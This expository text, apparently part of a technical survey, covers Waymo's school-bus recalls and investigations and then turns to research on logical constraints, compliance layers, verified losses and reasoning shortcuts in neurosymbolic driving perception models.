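Waymo gave its explanation in a December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

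The filing describes the cars' behaviour, not their code, but the conflict is easy to express in symbols:

- bus_signals_on ⇒ stand
- impeding_priority_vehicle ⇒ drive_on

Like the stop rule and its emergency exception, these two rules contradict each other when both conditions are true, so somebody has to rank them. Waymo changed the ranking so that a car no longer puts clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. On this account, the cars had recognised the bus but ranked the two rules wrongly, and a prediction had made *impeding_priority_vehicle* true when it should have been false. The engineers had not changed the rule about priority vehicles, but an update elsewhere in the software changed its effect. A safety argument that relied on the rule would have needed rechecking after that update.

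Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. On 24 November Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that Waymo had refused, and that the number of incidents in Austin had reached at least two dozen, with at least four since the update.

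Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Violation totals alone do not allow a comparison, because human drivers also encounter far more buses. A comparison would require knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo how often its cars did so, how they detected stopped school buses, and what criteria it used for letting a car proceed.

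The best-documented case after the update happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In daylight and clear weather, the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four other cars drove past the bus. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past too.

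The ranking of rules made no difference here because a human had supplied a false value for *bus_signals_on*. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Human assistance plainly failed at one step, but it is not yet known why the car could not tell for itself, in good light, whether the signals were on. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo had met the school district in December to review data collection on the buses' light patterns. Recognition was therefore under examination, though nobody has established it as a cause. The design of the question also matters. If a car could leave only when its own sensors and the assistant agreed that the signals were off, a wrong answer alone would not release it, but it would block the road more often, whenever its sensors mistook an ordinary bus for one with its signals on.

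On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The inquiry is meant to find out whether the new priority failed in some situations or something else was also wrong. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, though citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

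Eleven days later Waymo announced two more recalls, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. One concerns cars that enter closed motorway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Temporal logic can state that an order remains in force while the officer is out of sight, but an engineer has to think of that case and write a rule for it.

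Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, claims that its own approach, "Verifiable AI", "solves the alignment problem for self-driving vehicles", meaning that it keeps a learned driver to the behaviour people want. The company argues that this is easier on roads than in the open-ended world of language models, because traffic codes such as Texas's contain clear rules, or "invariants", that every driver must obey. It concedes that the code cannot determine how quickly to slow down after another car cuts in. The Texas code also includes the duty to remain stopped for a school bus, which is one of the clearest traffic rules. Such an invariant would have prevented the behaviour behind Waymo's first recall if it had outranked the rule about priority vehicles, but it would not have stopped the car in Austin once the software had accepted that the bus's signals were off.

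## Logical requirements in the training and output of a road-scene detector

The traffic rules in the previous section depend on facts such as "this bus has its signals on", which a network must first recognise. Engineers can also apply rules to that recognition step. These rules describe what can occur together in a street scene, not how to drive. For example, a traffic light is never red and green at once. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presented the first public driving dataset with such requirements expressed in logic. Giunchiglia told Computer Vision News (2022) that she wanted deep learning to follow ordinary software development, in which engineers write requirements first and then software that meets them.

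### 243 rules for 41 labels

The dataset has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Each road user or traffic light has a box around it, with labels that people chose from a list of 41. The list has 10 kinds of agent (such as pedestrian, bus and traffic light), 19 actions (such as braking and crossing, but also the colour of a light) and 12 locations. A detector has to predict the labels for each box.

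Giunchiglia and colleagues, who worked at Oxford, Oxford Brookes and TU Wien, wrote 243 rules by hand about which labels a box can have. The rules take three forms:

| Form | Number | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels exclude each other | 214 | ¬red ∨ ¬green | A traffic light cannot be red and green. |
| One label requires another, or one of several | 27 | ¬crossing ∨ pedestrian ∨ cyclist | Whatever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. |
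| A box has at least one label from a list | 2 | pedestrian ∨ car ∨ … ∨ traffic light | Every box contains an agent. |

The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the rules leave about 5 million of them.

Giunchiglia and colleagues used a logic solver to find and remove rules that followed from others, and kept only rules that all the human labels in the dataset satisfied. They also left out rules that people sometimes break, such as that pedestrians should cross at crossings.

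This procedure makes the rules agree with the labels, but not always with the world. The researchers dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some of the human labels were wrong. The final list includes the rule that a cyclist cannot brake, which makes sense only because the dataset's definition of "brake" mentions lit brake lights. Another rule excludes a traffic light that is both red and amber, although British lights show both just before green. Anyone who reuses the list with other data would have to check it again.

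### How often the detectors broke the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors on the labels alone. A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the label applies if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, reaching 99% at 0.9.

These percentages combine different kinds of error. At a threshold of 0.1, a light with a score of 0.8 for red and 0.15 for green counts as both, although the scores clearly favour red. At 0.9, many boxes may have no label with a high enough score. A box without labels breaks exactly two rules: that every box contains an agent, and that every agent other than a traffic light has a location. Most predictions broke about two rules, so empty boxes may account for many of the violations. But at a threshold of 0.5, all six detectors also produced plain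 contradictions by labelling some traffic lights both red and green.

### A penalty for breaking a rule

One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as the semantic loss described in the introduction. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed this penalty. In its original form, it measures only how well the network's output agrees with the rule, while the network's ordinary loss measures agreement with the correct labels.

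Suppose a network gives independent probabilities of 0.9 to a pedestrian, 0.1 to a red light and 0.6 to "stop". The one-way stop rule fails only if there is a pedestrian or a red light and the car does not stop:

- P(pedestrian or red) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91
- P(rule holds) = 1 − 0.91 × 0.4 = 0.636
- penalty = −ln 0.636 ≈ 0.45

The engineer chooses how heavily to weight this penalty relative to the ordinary loss. Raising *stop* to 0.7 lowers the penalty to 0.32, but lowering *pedestrian* from 0.9 to 0.8 also lowers it, to 0.40. The penalty therefore pushes the network somewhat towards missing pedestrians, and only the labelled images counteract this.

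Xu and colleagues found that a logical rule helps training most when labels are scarce. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. With labels for only 100 images, the rule raised accuracy from 78% to 98%. With labels for all the images, accuracy was about 99.3% with or without it.

For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues used fuzzy logic to give each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and penalised the shortfall from 1. They tried three standard versions of fuzzy logic. In the Gödel version, "or" takes the larger of two values and "and" takes the smaller, so the stop rule above has a truth value of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4. Splitting it into two rules, one for pedestrians and one for red lights, keeps the meaning but gives penalties of 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.5 in total. Xu and colleagues criticise this dependence on wording.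 The semantic loss avoids it but can require a lot of computation for complicated rules, while a fuzzy penalty needs only a short calculation for each rule.

### Correcting the output

The other remedy is to correct the labels after the network has scored them. The compliance layer in the introduction summed the probabilities of many combinations. A layer that needs less computation only compares scores, and raises the score of a required label to at least that of the label that implies it. In the example, it raises "stop" from 0.6 to 0.9, the score for *pedestrian*. At any threshold, "stop" now passes whenever *pedestrian* does, so no output can break the rule.

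If two labels exclude each other but both score high, the layer has to lower one of the scores. Suppose a light scores 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green. A layer that processes red first can limit green to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which leaves only red at a threshold of 0.5. If it processes green first, it limits red to 0.4 and leaves only green. The rule does not determine which label is right. If the light is green, the first order deletes the correct label, and the output is consistent but false. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) uses the term "symbol correctness" for a match between the predicted symbols and the true ones, which this output lacks. Training with rules can also produce consistent labels with the wrong meanings. The next section covers these reasoning shortcuts.

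For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues corrected the network's output with a solver. It looks for the combination of labels that satisfies all 243 rules and changes the fewest of the network's labels. The general problem is NP-complete, but the solver never needed more than about a millisecond for these rules.

This correction made all six detectors less accurate, possibly in part because of how it treats boxes without labels. The rules require a location and an action for a pedestrian but neither for a traffic light. Adding one of the two traffic-light labels therefore repairs a box without labels in one change, while labelling it as a pedestrian takes three. A solver that minimises changes will label every such box as a traffic light, even one around a pedestrian whose scores all fell just short of the threshold.

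A second version assigns a penalty to each label change. The penalty is larger if the detector is usually accurate on that label and its score was clear in this case. With these penalties, the correction no longer reduced accuracy.

### Accuracy and violations

Giunchiglia and colleagues measured accuracy with frame mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector puts the right labels on boxes that overlap enough with those drawn by people. The table shows results for their more lenient overlap requirement. It uses the Łukasiewicz version of the fuzzy penalty, which ranked best on average among the three versions on this measure.

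| Method | Average accuracy of the six detectors | Change for individual detectors | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.6 | – | more than 90% |
| Penalty in training | 30.3 | −0.3 to +1.4 | no significant reduction |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 29.3 | −0.4 to −0.2 | none |
| Correction with costs | 29.6 | 0 to +0.2 | none |
| Penalty and correction with costs | 30.4 | −0.2 to +1.4 | none |

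The penalty improved accuracy for four of the six detectors but hardly changed how often their outputs broke the rules. The correction removed every violation with little effect on accuracy. Because compliance and accuracy changed almost independently, neither can serve as evidence for the other in a safety argument.

The smallest differences in the table mean little, because each figure is the best from several settings of the threshold, the penalty's weight or both. Even the best combination scored only 31.8 out of 100, so a detector whose labels never contradict each other can still make many mistakes.

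### PiShield and later layers

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for building compliance layers. An engineer writes the rules in a text file as logic formulas or linear inequalities, and the package builds a layer that makes any network's outputs satisfy them. Engineers can add the layer to a finished network or train the network with it in place. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised accuracy from 28.8 to 30.3. Correcting finished detectors had gained at most 0.2 points, although the two experiments started from different baselines.

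One of the package's example files requires every traffic light to be red, yellow or green. A traffic light without power is none of these, so the layer can comply only by assigning it a wrong colour or removing the label "traffic light".

Linear inequalities are useful when a network outputs quantities. If two motors share a battery that supplies at most 10 kW and a network outputs 7 and 5 kW, a layer can subtract half the excess from each to give 6 and 4. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes HardNet, a layer that makes such corrections with a single formula, even if the limits change with the network's input. The formula works only if some set of outputs satisfies all the limits at once and there are no more limits than outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of linear limits, and its layer learns how to make the correction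 as the rest of the network is trained.

*Pinet* (2025) covers convex constraints, where a straight line between two permitted outputs never leaves the permitted region. Many safety rules are not convex. A drone may pass to the left or right of a tower, but the point halfway between those positions could be inside the tower. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes one approach to such cases, in which a second network learns to map the permitted region onto a ball, where a permitted point is easier to find.

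*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates curved limits by straight ones and repeats the correction. Suppose a tyre can transmit a total force of 10 units, and a network requests 9 for braking and 12 for cornering, which combine to √(81 + 144) = 15. A simplified version of the method reduces the total to 10.83 in the first step, 10.03 in the second and 10.00005 in the third. Each result is still slightly above the limit, so an engineer would set the limit a little lower than the tyre's real one. The paper proves that the method comes as close to the limits as desired, but only under certain regularity conditions. Each step also adds computing time whenever the network produces an output.

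Goertzen and colleagues found no loss in solution quality in a control task. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand the effect on quality less well when a layer changes the network's output a lot. Outputs can also be corrected outside the network. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks with harder rules than those of ROAD-R, which they consider very simple. On these tasks, an exact solver that repaired the finished network's outputs did better than correction layers used during training.

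On tasks with true-or-false outputs, the most accurate network tested was given no rules. It produced its outputs one after another and learned from the examples to break almost none of the rules. All the examples in those tasks satisfied the rules, and nothing guarantees that such a network will follow them in situations unlike its examples.

### A training loss with a machine-checked proof

Programmers usually translate a rule into a training penalty by hand, and they can make mistakes. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, point to an earlier path-planning system whose code was incomplete and differed from the mathematics in its paper. One difficulty was the end of a path, where there is no next step, so a rule about the "next" step needs a special definition.

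Chevallier and colleagues wrote their definitions in the theorem prover Isabelle. For a comparison such as a ≤ b, the loss is the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if it does not. "And" and "always" take the largest of the losses they cover, while "or" and "eventually" take the smallest. For example, if a path must always stay at least 0.1 from the centre of an obstacle, and its distances at three successive steps are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.25, the losses are 0, 0.04 and 0, so the loss for the whole path is 0.04.

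Training needs the derivative of the loss, which measures how the loss changes when the path changes slightly, but the functions "largest" and "smallest" do not have a derivative everywhere. Chevallier and colleagues therefore use smooth approximations, with a number γ that controls the amount of smoothing. They prove in Isabelle that the loss approaches zero as γ approaches zero if and only if the path satisfies the rule, and they also prove the formula for the derivative. Isabelle then generates the program that computes the loss and its derivative, and standard training software runs it, so nobody has to translate the logic into code by hand.

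The theorem covers only the loss, not the network that training produces. Chevallier and colleagues trained networks to follow a demonstrated path and obey a rule. The two goals conflicted, and the researchers acknowledge that the networks can slightly violate the rule. Their conclusion that the method gives "strong confidence that the learning agent will behave as specified" therefore goes further than their proof.

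Smoothing also makes the loss harder to interpret. The smallest value of γ that gave stable results was 0.005. At that value, even a 100-step path that stays well away from the obstacle has a loss of about 0.023. The reported loss for the obstacle rule was 0.026, so the path could have stayed out of the obstacle or entered it by about 0.02. An engineer would have to check the path itself against the rule to find out. The proofs also use exact real numbers, while the generated program rounds, as do the solvers for aircraft networks.

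A path may satisfy the rule and still hit the obstacle. In a simpler experiment without limits on speed and acceleration, the path sped up and crossed the whole obstacle between two time steps, so the rule held at every step. Chevallier and colleagues added a speed limit of 0.15 per step, which is less than the obstacle's diameter of 0.2. This prevents a jump through the middle, but a path could still cut across the edge between two steps and pass within 0.07 of the centre.

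Complicated rules can also slow training. Requiring a path to visit four points in a set order made each training step more than 70 times slower than a weaker rule that fixed the order only within two pairs of points.

### Evidence for a safety argument

A training penalty alone does not support a claim that the network complies with a rule, so engineers have to count violations in tests, as they would for any other trained behaviour. A machine-checked loss helps support a claim about the development process, that training used the rule as the engineers wrote it. If the trained network then performs badly, they can largely exclude an error in translating the rule into the loss and look for the cause in the rule, the data or the training settings.

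A compliance layer or a solver supports the stronger claim that no output contains a forbidden combination of labels. Engineers can confirm this during operation by checking every output against the rules, which is much easier than finding a way to repair an output that breaks them. The claim is most useful when another component depends on it. For example, a proof about a car's planning software might assume that a light is never both red and green, and the layer would ensure that the software's input meets that assumption.

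The first claim in the assurance case for the stop rule was that the network reports a red light when there is one. The layer does not establish this, so engineers need the error rate for each label after correction. They should also measure that rate separately for the boxes that the layer changed, because it may have replaced correct labels there.

The uncorrected scores are also worth keeping. If a traffic light scores high for both red and green, at least one score is wrong, and the car could slow down until the next images resolve the conflict. A layer that passes on only the repaired labels discards this warning. However, more than nine in ten of the ROAD-R detectors' predictions broke at least one rule, so a warning for every violation would be useful only with a detector that seldom breaks the rules.

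## Models that obey the rules with the wrong concepts

The ROAD-R detectors could learn the meaning of *red* and *pedestrian* from labelled examples, but such labels are expensive. According to Marconato and colleagues, engineers usually train neurosymbolic models only on the final decisions and rely on the rule to connect those decisions to the concepts. But several combinations of concepts may lead to the same decision, so a model can learn reasoning shortcuts, in which the decisions are correct but the learned concepts do not match their names.

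### Twenty-seven perfect networks

Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". A network predicts the two concepts, pedestrian and red light, and a compliance layer derives the decision from them.

| On the road | Correct decision | Reports that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
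| Red light only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |

The network can pair each situation with any report in its row and still get every image right, which gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments of concepts. One is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts, including one that reports every pedestrian as a red light and one that swaps the two names. All 27 get the same perfect score in training, so the score does not favor the intended assignment.

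*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* proves the general result. Let g be the true situation, α(g) the concepts that the network reports for it, and β the rule that turns concepts into a decision. The number of perfect assignments is the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data.

Suppose the data contain every situation and the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment of situations to concepts. The number of assignments that give the correct decisions is then the product of nⁿ over all decisions, where n is the number of situations that lead to each decision. For the car, one situation leads to one decision and three lead to the other, so the count is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. The theorem assumes that the true situation can be recognised from the image and that the rule allows only one decision in each situation. Neither assumption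 is unusual, but both make the problem easier than it is on a real road.

More images of the same kind do not help, since the count of 27 already assumes that all four situations occur. The paper's experiments confirm this for a task in which a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The training data contained all 100 pairs of digits. The experiments compared three ways of attaching the rule: a compliance layer, the semantic loss and a fuzzy-logic method. Among the 30 models with nearly perfect answers collected for each method, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, so the choice of method offers little protection.

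### The same network in an ambulance

The shortcuts do no harm as long as the car keeps its original task. Marconato and colleagues say that a model with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without, and that the shortcut doesn't affect its compliance with the rule. Shortcuts cause problems when somebody uses the concepts for another purpose.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives the example of an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Engineers change the rule and keep the trained network, as the modular design is supposed to allow. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance will not stop for that pedestrian in an emergency.

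Of the 27 assignments, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight would stop for every pedestrian but would hold the ambulance up at red lights when nobody is on the road. The other four would make every decision correctly under both rules. These counts are not probabilities, because training does not pick among the assignments at random. But the engineers could not tell from the car's record on its first task which assignment it has.

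Wrong concepts can also make a model's explanations wrong. A car that has stopped for a pedestrian may log a red light as the reason, which would mislead anyone who investigates its behaviour later. Marconato and colleagues add that errors can spread during further training. If the car later learns stop signs, its network may map them to the concept of a red light that it has already learned incorrectly.

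### Shortcuts in dashcam images

BDD-OIA is a public collection of frames from real driving videos. People have labelled each frame with the possible actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and with 21 concepts that explain them, such as a green light, a clear road or a solid line on the left. About 16,000 frames are for training and 4,500 for testing. Applying the formula above to the rules for this task gives a number of perfect assignments with more than 900 digits.

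The 2023 experiments used a compliance layer called DeepProbLog, with rules against combinations such as "stop" with "move forward". In the basic version, the network learned from the action labels alone, and the concept labels were used only to score it afterwards. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a network finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

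| Training | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| The same, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels alone, rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| No written rules, action and concept labels | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The basic version predicted actions well but concepts poorly. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts in every scene that called for that action, so those concepts merely encoded the action.

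The entropy term rewards a network for using all values of each concept equally often. It improved the concepts a little without making the actions worse. It can also make the concepts less accurate, because equal use would mean reporting a pedestrian in half of all frames, and pedestrians appear less often than that on most roads. Concept labels helped far more, raising the concept score by 21 points, but the action score fell by about three. One likely reason for that fall is that the network could no longer use its concepts to encode other information that helped it predict actions.

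Shortcuts explain only part of the weakness in the concepts. Even a network that learned directly from concept labels scored only about 60, so many of these concepts are hard to recognise or badly labelled. Left turns were badly labelled. In many frames where a left turn was possible, the annotators marked none of the concepts that would justify it, and every version with DeepProbLog learned to predict that those concepts were absent.

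The last row of the table weakens the case for using symbols. A network with no written rules, which learned from examples how to get from concepts to actions, did about as well on both scores as any version with rules. The benefit of the rules on this dataset was a guarantee that the actions never contradict each other.

In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a collection of test tasks for studying shortcuts more systematically. Marconato and colleagues explain that the true concepts in every task fully determine the correct answer. A model with the right concepts could therefore answer perfectly, and if a model learns the wrong concepts, a missing concept can't be the reason. Marconato and colleagues also cite this work as evidence that shortcuts affect a variety of tasks, including driving.

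### Four causes and what the remedies cost

The theorem shows where shortcuts come from. The rule may treat different situations alike, as the stop rule does with pedestrians and red lights. The data may lack some situations. The training objective may reward only correct decisions, and the network may be flexible enough to learn any assignment at all. Each of these causes suggests a remedy, and the two-concept car gives an idea of how far each one goes:

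| Remedy | Perfect assignments left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | – |
| Training on the ambulance rule as well | 4 | Correct decisions for emergencies |
| Concept labels for images with only a pedestrian | 9 | People who label concepts |
| Concept labels for all "stop" images | 1 | More of the same work |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 | A second network that redraws the scene |
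| Reconstruction, and labels for images with only a pedestrian | 2 | Both of these |
| Separate recognition of each concept | 1 | Inputs that divide into parts |

**Several tasks.** Training on a second rule eliminates every concept assignment that gives wrong answers under that rule. In the car example, three shortcuts remain after training on both rules, and they are wrong only about whether the light is red when a pedestrian is also present. The 2023 paper tested this approach with three pairs of handwritten digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3). A network that learns only their sums can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 and still get every sum right. A network that learns only their products can read the 2 as anything, because it appears only beside a 0. When the networks had to give both sum and product, their concept scores rose to at least 98 with all three methods. Second tasks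 are easy to find for digits, but for a car somebody has to think of a related task that separates the confused concepts and then collect the correct decisions for it.

**Reconstruction** requires a second network to redraw the image from the reported concepts and some numbers that describe style, such as the lighting and the colour of the cars. If the first network gives pedestrians and red lights the same label, the second lacks the information to draw the right one. This rules out merging two concepts but not swapping them, because swapping their names loses no information. The theorem also assumes that the style numbers contain nothing about the concepts. If they encode which objects are pedestrians, the scene can be redrawn perfectly even when the first network labels pedestrians as red lights. Redrawing a street is also much harder than redrawing a digit, and the 2023 paper did not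 test reconstruction or multi-task training on the dashcam images.

**Separate recognition** makes the report *pedestrian* depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and *red* only on the light. A lone pedestrian can then trigger only *pedestrian*, and must do so because the car has to stop. In the task with all 100 pairs of digits, the share of models with shortcuts fell to zero when the network processed each digit separately. Dashcam images don't come already divided in this way. The remedy also depends on complete data. If pedestrians appear in the training images only in front of red lights, a model can stop the car correctly every time without ever reporting *pedestrian*.

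The paper's experiment with incomplete data used only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, and shortcuts returned even when the model recognized each digit separately. In one possible shortcut, the model reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7. All the sums of even digits in the training data still come out right. For example, 0 + 6 becomes 1 + 5.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it takes the most work. Labelling 21 concepts in 16,000 frames takes 336,000 judgements, against 64,000 for the four actions. Labelling only some concepts takes less work but is less reliable than the theory suggests. In the experiment with 16 pairs, working through the sums shows that labels for just the digits 4 and 9 leave the correct assignment as the only perfect solution. Yet training with those labels alone did not find it, and the concept scores were 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 21.5 for the semantic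 loss and 0.2 for the fuzzy method. Adding both reconstruction and the entropy term raised the scores to 96.2, 47.2 and 98.5.

So a remedy that removes every shortcut in theory may still fail in practice, and how well it works depends on the method and the task. In the August 2026 revision of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still say that finding effective remedies that do not need much labelling is an open problem.

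### Doubt about the right concepts

If engineers cannot easily remove a shortcut, they might at least want the model to show which of its concepts are ambiguous, but ordinary training discourages this. Suppose a network is shown a lone pedestrian, and nothing in its training settles whether to report a pedestrian or a red light. To express that ambiguity, it would give each concept a probability of 0.5. But these networks usually treat the concepts as independent, so there would be a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of neither, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. A network that reports a red light with full confidence gives "stop", the correct decision, a probability of 1, so training rewards confidence in a concept that may be wrong.

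Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, address this by averaging the outputs of an ensemble of networks. They train the networks to make correct decisions with concepts that differ as much as possible. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another might label both as pedestrians. Both networks give "stop" a probability of 1, so the average is also 1, but the average for each of the two concepts is 0.5. If all the networks label green lights the same way, that concept keeps its high confidence.

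In the paper's experiments on four datasets, including the dashcam images, the method made the confidence of three kinds of model a better guide to which concepts to trust. It needs no concept labels, though engineers have to train several networks instead of one. If they can add only a few labels, the method can also help them choose which concepts to label by identifying those on which the networks disagree.

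Knowing that a concept is ambiguous does not resolve the ambiguity. An ambulance that stops whenever *pedestrian* has a probability of 0.5 would be safe for pedestrians, but it would also stop at every red light, and the emergency rule would be useless until somebody supplied labels. An ensemble's confidence is weaker evidence than its doubt, because its members may all have learned the same wrong shortcut.

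### A wrong concept inside a proof

In the stop-sign proof by Xie, Kersting and Neider, a detector trained on labelled signs served as a predicate. Marconato and colleagues consider the case where a third party's concept network supplies the predicate and may have learned its concepts through a shortcut.

A solver might check the property "whenever the concept network reports a pedestrian, the driving network outputs 'stop'". If the concept network comes from the car and reports all pedestrians as red lights, the condition is never true in ordinary scenes, so a driving network could satisfy the property there while ignoring pedestrians. If the concept network has swapped the two names, a proof establishes that the car stops at red lights. In both cases the solver works correctly and gives the same output as it would for a correct concept, because it works with the equations of the two networks,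 in which "pedestrian" is only a name for a number.

The detector's ordinary misses, discussed in the introduction, already limited such proofs, but a shortcut is worse. If a detector misses one sign in a hundred, the proof is still meaningful for the other 99, whereas a shortcut can change what the predicate means for every image. Engineers may also have good reason to trust the network, because it helped make perfect decisions in its previous use. If they take both the predicate and the driving decision from the same concept network, the two will agree with each other, which makes the proof more likely to succeed.

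### Scallop against purely neural models

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examined whether written rules make a model more dependable in other ways. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* compares purely neural models with models built with Scallop, the logic language in the landing system. Both kinds used the same type of image or sound network, but further neural layers produced the answer in the purely neural models, while a Scallop program produced it in the others.

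The table gives the neural model's result first and Scallop's second, with Scallop keeping its three most likely proofs. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The second-to-last column gives the share of its accuracy that a model loses when an attacker who knows the model makes tiny changes to the input. The last column gives the share it loses when the input is degraded by effects such as fog or blur.

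| Task | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Lost to attack (%) | Lost to corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3 / 96.3 | 0.345 / 0.030 | 99.1 / 10.4 | 58.4 / 47.9 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5 / 98.1 | 0.021 / 0.017 | 31.4 / 9.0 | 27.8 / 14.5 |
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2 / 71.3 | 0.127 / 0.164 | 97.2 / 94.3 | 19.6 / 18.7 |
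| Identify leaves | 86.3 / 81.8 | 0.066 / 0.075 | 60.0 / 70.5 | 30.2 / 29.7 |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2 / 84.8 | 0.047 / 0.084 | 66.4 / 86.9 | – |
| Trace paths between dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6 / 73.4 | 0.036 / 0.038 | 71.3 / 99.0 | – |

Symbols clearly helped with the digits. The first row exaggerates the advantage, since the neural model had hardly learned to add five digits. Counting is a fairer comparison because both models were about equally accurate, and Scallop lost less than a third as much accuracy to attacks as the neural model. Scallop also needed less data to learn addition. With 5% of the training examples for sums of three digits, its accuracy was 92%, compared with 18% for the neural model.

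Scallop helped little or not at all on photographs, leaves and speech. The rules for photographs used concepts such as "has wheels", but an aeroplane's wheels may not be visible in flight. With 5% of the photographs, the neural model scored 41% and Scallop 30%. A rule seems to help when it does a difficult part of the task correctly. For example, a program that adds exactly spares the network from having to learn addition.

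Richards and colleagues also measured parity, the difference in accuracy between speakers from well-represented groups and those from under-represented ones. The neural model had a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Scallop's gap was 11.2 points with three proofs, 7.5 with ten, 6.6 with fifteen and 2.6 with twenty. Only the gap with twenty proofs is smaller than the neural model's, and these results have no error bars, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. An engineer would need to repeat the training several times before claiming that rules make speech recognition fairer.

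### One dot on and off

The study found a shortcut in one task, Pathfinder, where a model decides whether a path connects two dots in an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The Scallop version first outputs about 3,000 facts about which pixels contain a dot and which neighbouring pixels a line connects, and a program then uses them to look for a connected path. When Richards and colleagues plotted these facts over the images, they did not match the dots and lines. The model had marked a path in the same place in every image and added or removed a single dot to give its answer. It was as accurate as the neural model, but attacks removed nearly all of that accuracy.

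Richards and colleagues conclude that models with shortcuts are more vulnerable to attack. A causal link is plausible, because an attacker who can flip the one dot flips the answer. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a single task, and Scallop was also more vulnerable than the neural model on leaves and speech, for which they report no shortcut. Something else about these models may make them easier to attack. Testing the link would require training several models on one task, some with the shortcut and some without, and attacking them all.

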